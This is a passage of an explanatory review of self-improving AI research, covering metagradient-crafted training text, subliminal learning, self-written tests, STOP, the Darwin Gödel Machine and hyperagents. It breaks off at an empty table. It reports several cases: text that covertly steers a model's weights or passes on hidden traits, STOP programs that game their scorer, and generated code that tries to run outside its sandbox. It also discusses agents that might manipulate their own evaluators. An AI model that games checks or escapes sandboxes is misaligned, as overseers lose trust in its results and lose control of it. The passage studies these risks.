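Here $D$ is the dataset, $\mathcal{A}$ is the target's entire training run, and $\Phi$ is the score of the trained target. The reward $r_i$ is how fast the score would rise if example $i$ counted slightly more. The program computes this reward by working backward through all 96 steps of the target's training, which is why the researchers call it a *metagradient*.

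One round of the QR experiment went as follows:

1. The generator wrote four paraphrases of each article in the batch.
2. The program trained GPT-2 on all of them and compared the 441 weights with the pattern. The loss for each weight was $\ln(1+e^{-20\,Y\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the weight's change and $Y$ is +1 or −1, depending on the direction the pattern required. The score was higher when the average of these losses was lower.
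3. It calculated a reward for every paraphrase.
4. It trained the generator to write more like the paraphrases that had earned more than others of the same article.
5. It reset GPT-2 to its original weights.

After 200 rounds, the generator had written nearly 20 million paraphrases.

### When per-example rewards are accurate

The researchers want to change the generator, whereas the metagradient describes a change to the example weights. The two changes are similar because making a text 1% more likely means that it appears in the training data about 1% more often, which is much like counting it 1% more. However, doubling a text's weight and doubling its frequency have the same effect on the average gradient but produce different amounts of random variation around it.

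Thrush and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the generator's gradient is of the order of

$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T},$$

where $\eta$ is the target's learning rate, $B$ its batch size and $T$ its number of training steps. The error is small when the batches are large and the learning rate is small relative to the number of steps. The proof needs several assumptions:

- the target trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on small random batches;
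- its loss is smooth and convex, so that the optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum;
- its gradients are bounded but always vary somewhat from example to example, in every direction;
- the final score is bounded and changes smoothly with the target's weights;
- the generator's probabilities, and the expected score as a function of its weights, also change smoothly;
- the generator learns by a simpler rule than the one in the experiments.

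A neural network's loss is generally not convex, and the successful experiments trained the target with Adam rather than SGD. The theorem is therefore a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work on GPT-2.

### Why Adam worked and SGD did not

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with tiny gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. SGD makes no such adjustment. For a single SGD step, the reward reduces to

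$$r_i = -\eta\,\nabla\Phi \cdot g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. It measures only whether the example, taken alone, pushes the target in a helpful direction.

With Adam, an example also affects the number by which the optimizer divides, which adds further terms. Thrush and colleagues conclude that these terms are essential. One plausible reason is that, on Adam's first step, a weight moves by nearly the same amount whatever the size of its total gradient $G$, roughly

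$$-\eta\,\frac{G}{|G| + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Usually only the sign of $G$ matters. An example therefore earns credit mainly for weights on which the rest of the batch is almost evenly balanced, because there it can tip the sign. That is useful information if the goal is a pattern of rises and falls.

The evidence for Adam is clearest in a smaller version of the QR experiment, whose goal was a picture of the number 67 made from 42 weights. The researchers tested each generator on articles it had not paraphrased during training. Only one that they had trained with Adam and all 96 steps got every pixel right, and that took a second run with different articles. SGD failed even though they tried up to 14 learning rates. (They ran the QR experiment only once, without a separate test on new articles.)

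In another experiment, the score was how well the target predicted text in Spanish, French, German or Italian. The prompt asked only for paraphrases of English articles, yet the generator learned to write in the right language with Adam, though not with SGD. After training on 10 million tokens of the SGD version's output, Llama's perplexity on Spanish text (lower means better prediction) fell from 204 to 54. With the Adam version's output it fell to 31, while text from an untrained generator raised it to 218. So SGD's rewards did carry useful information, but not enough to produce the intended text.

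The paraphrases that encoded the 67 still read roughly like paraphrases, apart from stray fragments such as "toByteArray" in the middle of a sentence. When the goal was to shrink the weights of GPT-2's output layer, the generator ended up writing nonsense. Text can thus have a precise effect on weights without looking unusual, depending on the effect.

None of this was self-modification, because the generator and GPT-2 were separate models and the generator had no access to GPT-2's weights. The researchers chose the pattern, and their program had full access to GPT-2 and calculated the gradients. A model that writes self-edits could target particular weights in this way only if its developers gave it similar information. Even then, it could make only changes that training on some text can produce.

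### Does the writer have to be the learner?

Zweiger and colleagues suggested using reinforcement learning to train a separate teacher to write whatever helps a student most, and Thrush and colleagues built something close to this. Their success with two unrelated models shows that text can steer a model's weights precisely even when a different model writes it. Text can also work on a model it wasn't optimized for. In the Spanish experiment, the researchers had tuned the generator to help the instruction-following version of Llama. When they trained the base version on the same text, its perplexity fell from 163 to 20. But the two versions are closely related, so this doesn't show that the text would help models in general.

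SEAL's results support the same conclusion. In its single-passage tests, training on text written by GPT-4.1 worked almost as well as training on the model's own text. A given text also leads to the same update whoever wrote it.

Who writes the text can still matter indirectly, because different models write different sentences. Self-written text has an advantage here because of the zero result. When a model trains on text it wrote after reading a passage, its ordinary habits of wording cancel out on average, leaving the effect of the passage and the prompt that came with it. If another model wrote the text, part of the update would go into imitating that model's style.

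This might help explain why, in the June 2025 figures for SEAL's 200-passage test, GPT-4.1's text did slightly worse than the model's own text from before the outer loop. But the gap is only about 16 questions, and nobody tested this explanation.

*Subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is better evidence that the writer's identity matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers that never mentioned cats. A student model trained on those sequences sometimes came to prefer cats anyway, and might name them when asked about its favorite animal.

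Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that had started from independent random weights. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), they also gave a theoretical reason why a shared starting point should help. A simplified version goes like this. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and suppose the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta$ as it acquires the preference. Its output on the number task changes by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to match that output, with half the squared error as its loss, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}\!J\Delta$. We can compare this with the teacher's own change:

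$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top}\!J\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's move therefore never points away from the teacher's, even though the task has nothing to do with cats. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, and the argument no longer holds. (Even with shared weights, it applies to the move as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer.)

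Newer work makes it doubtful that teacher and student models must share a starting point. If they had to, a model could pass things to itself through text that it couldn't pass to an unrelated model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varies the starting weights, the training data and its order, and the models' size and architecture, and concludes that teacher and student need not share any of them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) is more moderate. It reports that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same one, but can cross between models if the teacher's prompts cover a wide range of subjects. The cause is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, the fine-tuning method that SEAL also uses.

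On this evidence, some kinds of transfer are more reliable when the same model writes the training text and learns from it, but text from other sources can also steer a model's weights. Using the same model also has a practical disadvantage, because that is when subliminal learning is most consistent. If the model's prompt contains a stray instruction while it writes, the instruction may affect its weights even though a person checking the training text would find no trace of it.

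## What does a fixed learning procedure rule out?

Training text can steer a model's weights precisely, as the QR code demonstrated, but only through a learning procedure that the developers have fixed. A model may fail to reach an improvement because the architecture can't express it, because the optimizer would take too long to get there, or because the reward doesn't favor it. Better training text can often make up for a slow optimizer, but it can't extend the architecture. And if the reward never depends on a skill, the model isn't rewarded for writing the text that would teach it.

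### Three limits in a network with one weight

Take the network $f(x) = wx$ with $w = 1$ and the loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$. Training on a pair $(x, y)$ changes the weight to

$$w' = w + \eta\,x\,(y - wx).$$

The architecture makes $f(0)$ equal 0 whatever the weight is. If we train on the pair (0, 5), the loss stays at 12.5 because $x = 0$ makes the update zero. More data or a different optimizer wouldn't help. Adding a second weight, so that $f(x) = wx + b$, would solve the problem, but that changes the architecture. The network also can't fit the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 3) together, since the first needs $w = 3$ and the second needs $w = 1.5$. The best compromise is $w = 1.8$, which gets both wrong.

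The optimizer affects the cost of getting somewhere. Suppose we repeat the pair (1, 3) at a learning rate of 0.1. Each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 3, so after $n$ steps

$$w = 3 - 2 \times 0.9^n.$$

The weight passes 2 on the seventh step. At a learning rate of 0.5, it reaches 2 in one step. Both runs approach the same weight and differ only in the number of steps.

Whoever writes the data can sometimes compensate for a low learning rate by exaggerating the target. The pair (1, 11) moves the weight from 1 to 2 in one step at a learning rate of 0.1, although repeating the pair would keep moving the weight toward 11. Data can also make training fail. The pair (5, 15) fits $w = 3$ exactly, but at the same rate it moves the weight from 1 to 6, then to −1.5, and then further from 3 with each step.

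A model has less room to exaggerate when its training examples are text. In the previous section's two-output model, one step can raise the logit by at most the learning rate, because containing an output is the most an example can do to raise that output's probability. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% means raising the logit by 4.6. At a learning rate of 0.1, that takes about 56 steps even if every example contains the desired output. A model that also sets its learning rate, as in SEAL's puzzle experiment, could do it in fewer steps.

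The reward determines which of the reachable weights the system searches for. Suppose an outer loop lets the one-weight network choose its own training pairs, but tests only whether $f(1)$ is positive. The starting weight already passes, and so do 2 and 3, so pairs that lead to $w = 3$ get no more reward than pairs that leave the weight unchanged. Likewise, if every self-edit in SEAL's outer loop received the same reward, the average update would be zero, as it is for unfiltered output.

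SEAL's reward depends on how well the model answers questions about the passage it has just trained on, not on whether it still remembers earlier passages. When the researchers kept every update, the model's accuracy on earlier passages declined. Some of this forgetting might have happened under any reward, but nothing in the outer loop trained the model to avoid it.

### What a fixed update rule can still produce

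A fixed optimizer doesn't force a network to learn the way the optimizer does. Suppose a network keeps a value $v$ in its memory, starting at 1, and predicts $vx$. When it sees the right answer $y$, it changes its memory to

$$v' = v + a\,x\,(y - vx),$$

where $a$ is a weight that starts at 0, so at first the network ignores the answers it sees. We show it the pair (1, 3), ask again about $x = 1$, and train $a$ on the second prediction. That prediction is $1 + 2a$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(2a-2)^2$. Gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 moves $a$ to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.784, and eventually close to 1.

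Suppose we stop training, freeze $a$, and reset the memory. If we then show the network the pair (1, −4), its prediction moves from 1 to about −4 after that single example. One optimizer step would have closed only a tenth of that distance. The optimizer has produced a network that corrects its predictions faster than the optimizer would, even though the optimizer's own rule never changed.

In-context learning is when a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The weights stay the same, but the procedure the model uses on those examples may differ greatly from gradient descent. This is also why a large enough network with memory can imitate a self-referential one. But what such a network learns lasts only as long as its memory, and training has to reward the ability to learn this way. In our example, $a$ would have stayed at 0 if we had never asked about $x = 1$ a second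 time. The example was also unusually easy, because we built the formula for updating $v$ into the network and left only one number to find.

*The Computational Boundary of Inference* (Lu, 2026) reviews proofs that suitable language models can run any computer program. The proofs assume conditions such as unlimited storage, exact responses to every instruction and no limit on running time, so they don't establish this for every deployed model.

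### Self-revision and computability

Lu proves that a system that can rewrite its own learning procedure can solve only problems that some fixed program could also solve, provided that a computer can carry out each of the system's steps.

The proof concerns decision tasks, which ask a yes-or-no question about every possible input, such as whether a number is prime. Let $A$ be any outside source of answers that the system may consult, for example a database. The class $\mathcal{C}(A)$ contains every task that some program with access to $A$ can decide correctly for all inputs. Now let $s_t$ be the system's complete state after $t$ steps. It includes the solver, the memory, the training code, the evaluator and the part that makes improvements. Each step is

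$$s_{t+1} = T^A(s_t),$$

where a program with access to $A$ can compute $T^A$. The theorem is that if this process stops on every input with the right answer to a task $D$, then $D$ was already in $\mathcal{C}(A)$. This remains true however often the system rewrites its own improver.

The proof replaces the self-revising system with a fixed program that simulates it one step at a time. The program stores the current improver as data and follows its instructions. When the improver replaces itself, the program switches to the new version. The fixed program therefore gives the same answers as the self-revising system. Neither can solve the halting problem for programs that use $A$, which means deciding for every such program whether it will ever stop.

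The simulation has to include the choice of solver. For any single input to a yes-or-no problem, either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is right. A system that always chose the right one could decide any yes-or-no problem, so making that choice is as hard as solving the original problem.

Lu also considers systems that may revise an answer indefinitely. One such system could start by answering "it never stops" about every program, then change its answer if it sees the program stop. It would change each answer at most once and eventually be right about every program. But a user could never tell whether an answer of "it never stops" was final. If a computable rule could always pick a moment when the answer was right, an ordinary program could solve the halting problem by following it.

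This does not limit self-improvement in practice, because $\mathcal{C}(A)$ has no limit on running time, memory or program length. Perfect chess is a computable task, though no existing computer could work it out by trying every line of play. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding correct answers to a table. The number of questions it can answer quickly can keep growing forever without the agent leaving the class it started in.

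The theorem also sets only an upper limit, and a particular fixed procedure may fall far short of it. The one-weight network can't decide whether a number is prime, whatever its training data. The proof establishes only that some fixed program, one general enough to run other programs, can match any self-revising system. A language model that can write and run code, and store the results, already comes close to having such a program available. A fixed learning procedure therefore rules out little of what such a model can compute. The main limits are on efficiency, because a better procedure might find the same solution with far less data or time, and on what the model learns to do, which the developers' reward still determines.

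Self-revision doesn't guarantee greater efficiency, either. In an experiment by Lu, a learner could revise the program it used to choose questions for a teacher. The experiment measured the share of future questions that the learner could already answer from the teacher's replies. After the mix of questions changed, the self-revising learner recovered to 49.7%, while a simple fixed rule reached 53.2% and examined far fewer samples per episode (768, compared with 49,920). Before the change, the learner had accepted revisions that raised its measured score without raising the true share. The task was artificial and involved no language model, so it offers little evidence about SEAL.

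### Why a learner may need some fixed limits

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, argue for keeping part of a learner fixed. The paper uses the 2025 list of five things an agent might change, which the first section described. Its theorem is about *capacity*, meaning how many different patterns a family of predictors can fit.

One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the family can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination. The family of rules that label every number above some threshold "yes" has a VC dimension of 1. It can label a single point either way, but with two points it can't label the smaller "yes" and the larger "no". The family of rules that label numbers by the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$ has a VC dimension of $d + 1$.

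High capacity makes a good fit less informative. Suppose we label 20 points by flipping a coin. A model family that can produce every combination of labels on those points will fit them perfectly, but it will do no better than chance on the next point.

Wang and colleagues consider every predictor that an agent could reach through modifications that its own decision rule would accept. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from finite data if and only if this whole collection has a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that for any desired accuracy, we can state in advance how many examples are enough, whatever the source of the examples. If the VC dimension is at most $K$, the number needed for an error within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, grows roughly as

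$$\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

If modifications can raise $K$ without limit, no number of examples is enough for every case.

A revised version of the paper adds that limiting each family separately isn't enough. An agent might move between families that each contain a single predictor and so have a VC dimension of 0. If it could eventually reach every possible predictor this way, the VC dimension of all the families combined would have no finite limit.

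Changing only the optimizer doesn't change the collection. By this theorem, a model can therefore pick its own learning rate without endangering the guarantee, as long as training still finds the predictor that fits the data best. A better optimizer also can't provide the guarantee for a learner with unlimited capacity. SEAL meets the condition because its architecture is fixed, but the resulting guarantee is nearly useless for a large model. For one common type of network with $W$ weights, Wang and colleagues use a capacity limit proportional to $W \log W$. With 7 billion weights, that product is about 160 billion, far more than the number of examples in any of SEAL's fine-tuning runs.

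The theorem also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source. A model that writes its own training text, and learns to choose it for its effect, breaks this assumption. The theorem gives a worst-case bound, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks often learn much better than such bounds predict. An agent that exceeds the limit therefore loses a guarantee but may still learn well. Their stronger result, in which the agent drives itself past any limit, requires a goal that rewards extra capacity for its own sake, which few developers would choose.

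To preserve the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose accepting a modification only if it passes two gates. It must keep the learner within a fixed capacity limit, and it must improve on separate validation data by more than

$$2\varepsilon_V + \tau,$$

where $\varepsilon_V$ is the possible error of the validation score and $\tau$ is a chosen margin. If both are one percentage point, a new version must score more than three points better. Each accepted modification then almost certainly lowers the true error rate by at least one point. A learner with an error rate of 30%, in a family whose best predictor has 10%, could therefore accept at most 20 modifications.

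The experiments provide modest support. In one simulation, a learner that kept enlarging its family of predictors ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for a learner with a capacity limit. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues kept the family fixed and compared a learner that stopped training at a set budget with one that continued. Accuracy barely differed, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The gap between test loss and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058 in the learner that continued, and a later round of corrections helped it slightly less. But the reported uncertainty in each gap is larger than the difference between them. Neither learner in that study rewrote any part of itself, so the comparison mainly illustrates how too much training can affect a learner.

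The gates work only if the agent can't loosen them. Wang and colleagues suggest placing them outside the parts that the agent can edit, or requiring every change to the gates to respect the same limit. Their argument therefore doesn't require developers to keep the whole learning procedure fixed, since an agent could rewrite a great deal within a fixed limit.

### If the model wrote its own test

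SEAL's reward, $r(SE, \tau, \theta)$, depends on questions that people wrote. If the model wrote its own questions, as Zweiger and colleagues suggest, it would influence both the self-edit $SE$ and the test $\tau$, including the answers.

Such a test could still be informative, because the model would write it with the passage in view and answer it without the passage. A wrong answer could show that the update had failed to store something. Without this difference in information, a self-written test can be uninformative. For example, if the one-weight network used its own prediction as the right answer to $x = 1$, it would train on the pair (1, 1), the loss would be zero, and its weight would not change.

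The same misunderstanding could also affect both the self-edit and the test. Suppose the model misreads 1987, the year the bridge closed to cars, as 1978. It writes a self-edit with the wrong year and a test question with 1978 as the answer. The model fails the question before the update and passes it afterwards, so the self-edit earns a reward for storing a false date. It would not have earned that reward if the test had used the correct year.

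The danger is greater if the outer loop also trains the model to write questions. The expected reward for one passage would be

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{SE}\sum_{\tau} p_\theta(SE \mid C)\; p_\theta(\tau \mid C)\; r(SE, \tau, \theta).$$

Developers could have a frozen copy of the model write the questions, so that training improves only the self-edits. If they trained the model on both the questions and the self-edits, it would learn to write questions that it could easily answer after its updates, such as five versions of one simple question about the opening date. Without a frozen copy, training only the self-edits might still change the questions, because the same weights would produce both.

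Zweiger and colleagues did not test the proposal, but they describe other researchers' methods for improving mathematical performance without known answers. Some of these methods reward whichever answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct, so they can help or harm. If a model is right 60% of the time on a problem with two possible answers, the majority of five attempts will be correct 68% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority will be correct only 32% of the time.

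Chen and colleagues classify 318 of the papers in their survey as self-evaluation. They rank sources of feedback from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's unaided assessment of itself, and observe that stronger feedback goes with stronger demonstrated improvement. In their account, self-training works for code and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, and gets worse where they can't. Models that reward themselves also learn to exploit weaknesses in their own judging. This pattern comes from many studies, not a controlled comparison, so tasks with reliable checkers may also be easier to improve on for other reasons. By this ranking, questions based on a passage should be more reliable than unaided self-assessment but less reliable than a proof checker.

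Even a model that wrote only accurate questions would have to decide what to ask about. Lu proves that if two situations look identical to a system but call for different answers, no rule can give the right answer in both. Suppose a model trains on questions it writes about a passage on a bridge. One group of users will ask when the bridge closed, another will ask how engineers built it, and the model has room to learn only one of these well. The passage is the same in both cases, so the model can't find out which group it will serve by writing more questions. It could find out from a single message from the users or a record of what they asked before.

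## What happens when a system can edit its own improvement procedure?

In SEAL, the model writes its own training text, but people write the prompt that tells it what kind to produce. The smallest step beyond SEAL is to let the model write that prompt too. A larger step is to let a model rewrite the program that runs it, including the code that plans the next rewrite. Researchers have tried both, and in their experiments, permission to edit an improvement procedure helped only when the model could make good edits.

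### A model that writes its own template

In January 2026, Cheong and colleagues repeated SEAL's passage experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, and had it write its own templates, each containing an instruction for producing training text and a set of hyperparameters. The update is still ordinary next-token training.

In each round, the model writes five templates and fills in each one three times for each of 50 passages, which makes 750 self-edits. The program scores each self-edit as in SEAL. For each passage, it keeps the two templates that helped most and the best text from each, then fine-tunes the model on them. The outer loop therefore trains the model both to write templates and to fill them in.

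In one version of the experiment, the model could carry lessons from round to round only in its weights. In the other, the program kept an archive of templates and their scores, and showed the model the two best and two worst. The archive started with four human-written templates from SEAL.

Cheong and colleagues compared both versions with two of SEAL's human-written prompts, "Implications" and "Rewrite". The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 new passages.

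| Rounds of outer-loop training | "Implications" | "Rewrite" | Model's templates, no archive | Model's templates, archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 50.3 | 26.3 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 26.3 | 46.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 45.6 | 27.9 | 45.1 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 43.6 | 28.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 36.5 |

The best model-written template reached 45.1%, while the human-written prompt "Rewrite" reached 50.3% before any outer-loop training. After two rounds, their scores were nearly equal, mainly because training had made the results with "Rewrite" worse. Cheong and colleagues suspect that the outer loop favored shorter, safer paraphrases, which contained fewer facts.

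The 4.4% in the archive version shows a danger of giving the model more control. Each score in the last two columns depends on one template that the model wrote once and used for all 200 passages. For the 4.4% score, it chose a learning rate of 0.0015, high enough to severely damage the updated model. Two of its training templates used an even higher rate, and their poor scores put them among the archive's bad examples. In the next round, the model chose 0.0005.

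Without an archive, the model settled on templates for generating metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. One template's example of a metaphor was "Photosynthesis is like a factory producing energy". Sentences like this are unlikely to help a model remember specific facts, such as when a bridge closed.

The five instructions written in each round also became more alike in both versions. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it.

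The selection rule helps explain why. The program keeps two templates for each of 50 passages, so it can produce up to 100 training examples of how to write a template, but these contain at most five different templates. Suppose the model is equally likely to write any of the five, and one is slightly better than the others on every passage. That template makes up half of the examples ($q = 0.5$), although the model writes it only a fifth of the time ($p = 0.2$). The average push toward it is $q - p = 0.3$, the same formula as for the model with two outputs. The push is equally strong whether the template is better by 20 points or by a tenth of a point.

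The archive made the narrowing worse. After the first round, no new template scored high or low enough to replace an entry, so the model kept seeing the same four examples. Its prompt also recommended staying close to the hyperparameters of the best two examples. The model ended up asking for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications, which was roughly a mixture of the two best human templates in the archive.

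The comparison has limits. Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training text, and they ran the human prompts with settings that SEAL's developers had tuned for an older model. A more capable model might also write better templates. But Qwen3-8B could use "Rewrite" or anything better, and it did not find a template that matched the best human result.

### A frozen model with an editable improver

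Other researchers have kept the weights fixed and let the code around them change. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, start with an *improver*, a short program that tries to improve other programs:

$$s' = I(u, s, L).$$

An improver takes a current solution $s$, a function $u$ that scores solutions, and a language model $L$, and returns a new solution $s'$. The first improver prompts the model for several better versions of the solution, scores them, and returns the best.

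Because the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\, I_{t-1},\, L).$$

The old improver, $I_{t-1}$, appears twice in this formula, once as the program that makes the edits and once as the text it edits. The score $\hat u$ is the average quality of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of test tasks.

In the main experiment, the solutions were programs that had to predict whether the bits selected by a hidden rule from a ten-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The programs learned from examples, some of which had wrong labels. With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used well-known search methods, such as keeping the best few solutions and developing each further.

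Zelikman and colleagues then took one improver that GPT-4 had rewritten over four rounds and tested it on five other tasks, without changing it further.

| Task | Score with the first improver (%) | Score with the rewritten improver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| String grid distance, a text-manipulation puzzle | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| Satisfying random logical formulas | 21.2 | 75.1 |
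| Dividing a network to cut the most links | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| The bit puzzle without wrong labels | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The improver had not been tuned on any of these tasks, so it had become better at improving programs in general, or at least small ones that a computer can score quickly.

Weaker models could also edit the improvement procedure but mostly failed to make it better. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell over successive rounds, and only 12% of GPT-3.5 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them incorrectly or too simply.

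Zelikman and colleagues write that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model never changes. The model is a major part of the system, but fixed weights don't by themselves rule out self-modification, as Kirsch and Schmidhuber's argument about networks with memory shows. The more practical limitation is that every new improver depends on the same model's ability to write code.

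The scoring functions were also outside the system's control, though some generated programs exploited them. One program for the bit puzzle returned its answers in an unexpected format and received an accuracy score of over 1,000%. Zelikman and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 10,000 improvements to the first improver, and a simple text check found that 0.42% of them tried to run code outside a protected environment. A written warning did not reduce the rate.

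### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

STOP keeps only its latest improver, so a bad rewrite can make later ones worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep an archive of earlier versions instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and a program that lets it run commands and edit files. One cycle goes as follows:

1. A fixed rule selects a parent from the archive. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
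2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and describes one new feature that might help.
3. The parent receives this description as a programming task and adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

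A Gödel machine would need a proof before the third step, whereas this system relies on the test afterwards.

After 80 cycles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a specific piece of text, and a procedure that made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best.

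Two simpler versions of the system did worse. In one, the original agent wrote every new agent, so improved agents never did the rewriting. This system made progress at first but soon leveled off. The other had no archive and always built on its latest working agent, and it made very little progress on SWE-bench.

The first comparison is evidence that the agents became better at rewriting agents as well as at the benchmark tasks. Zhang and colleagues had expected this, because changing an agent's code is itself a programming task. The second comparison shows why the researchers keep mediocre agents. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included two that scored below their parents, at cycles 4 and 56.

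Yet a high score is an imperfect sign that an agent will have good descendants. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore guides its search with a measure based on how well groups of related agents perform.

The improvements were more in the agent's code than in the model. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. Zhang and colleagues also imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and thereby change their weights, but they leave this for future work because training such a model takes so much computing.

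### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes one part of its rewriting procedure, the prompt that turns logs into a description of the next feature. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; revised in November) makes this part editable too. A *hyperagent* is a single program in which a *task agent* does the assigned work and a *meta agent* rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. The meta agent's initial prompt is little more than a request to modify any part of the code.

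The ability to edit the improvement procedure matters mainly outside programming. A system that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. A hyperagent can improve its meta agent, the part that does the rewriting, separately from its skill at the task.

Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on two tasks together. The agents had to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper and write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agents had to write a new reward function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

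Each version ran five times for 100 cycles. The table gives the median test scores. For paper review, a score of 1 would mean perfect accuracy.

| Version | Paper review | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
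| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The starting score of 0.0 for paper review makes the improvement look larger than it was. The initial agent failed because its answers had the wrong format, while flipping a coin would have been right about half the time. The advantage over the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either task. Hyperagents are still impressive because they reached at least a similar level without people adapting the rewriting procedure to the new tasks.

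To find out whether the meta agents had learned something general, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a third task, grading solutions to problems from mathematical olympiads. They froze each meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. They then measured the gain

$$\text{imp@50} = \text{accuracy of the best new agent} - \text{accuracy of the starting agent}.$$

The researchers selected the new agent that performed best on separate validation problems. They also transferred the two parts of a hyperagent separately, so they could see which part caused the gain.

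| What they transferred from the earlier tasks | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The meta agent alone accounted for almost the entire gain. This is the clearest evidence among these experiments that a system became better at improving, not only at its original tasks. But the starting agents again scored about zero, and the initial task agent did so because it gave answers in the wrong format. Part of the 0.620 therefore comes from fixing the format, which the original meta agent usually failed to do in 50 attempts. The transferred meta agents were much better than a very weak starting point, which the researchers had deliberately kept simple.

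The advantage of starting with transferred code also mostly disappeared in a longer experiment. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep rewriting both parts for 200 cycles. Those with transferred code reached 0.640 on mathematics grading and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some of what the meta agents had learned is visible in their code. They had added a memory for plans and explanations and a tool that compared scores across versions. In one note, the system recorded that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh, and that it should combine version 55's critical reasoning with version 64's better balance. Such record-keeping would be an obvious addition for a human engineer, but the system added it without being told to.

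### The parts that stayed fixed

In the main experiments, hyperagents could not change the language model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of cycles or the rule for selecting parents. The selection rule gives each agent $i$ in the archive a weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{mid})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{mid}$ is the average score of the best three agents, and $n_i$ is its number of working offspring. The probability of selecting an agent is proportional to this weight.

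Suppose $\alpha_{mid}$ is 0.5. An agent with a score of 0.6 and four offspring has a weight of about 0.15, while one with a score of 0.4 and no offspring has a weight of about 0.27. The program is therefore nearly twice as likely to choose the lower-scoring agent. An agent that could change this formula could influence which agents produce the next generation, whether or not it wrote better code.

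Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from manipulating their evaluations, and to make runs comparable. In preliminary experiments, they also let hyperagents modify the selection rule. They accept that any working system has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective, and describe hyperagents as moving that boundary outward.

The following table compares the main experiments with each system:

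| Part | Model-written templates | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
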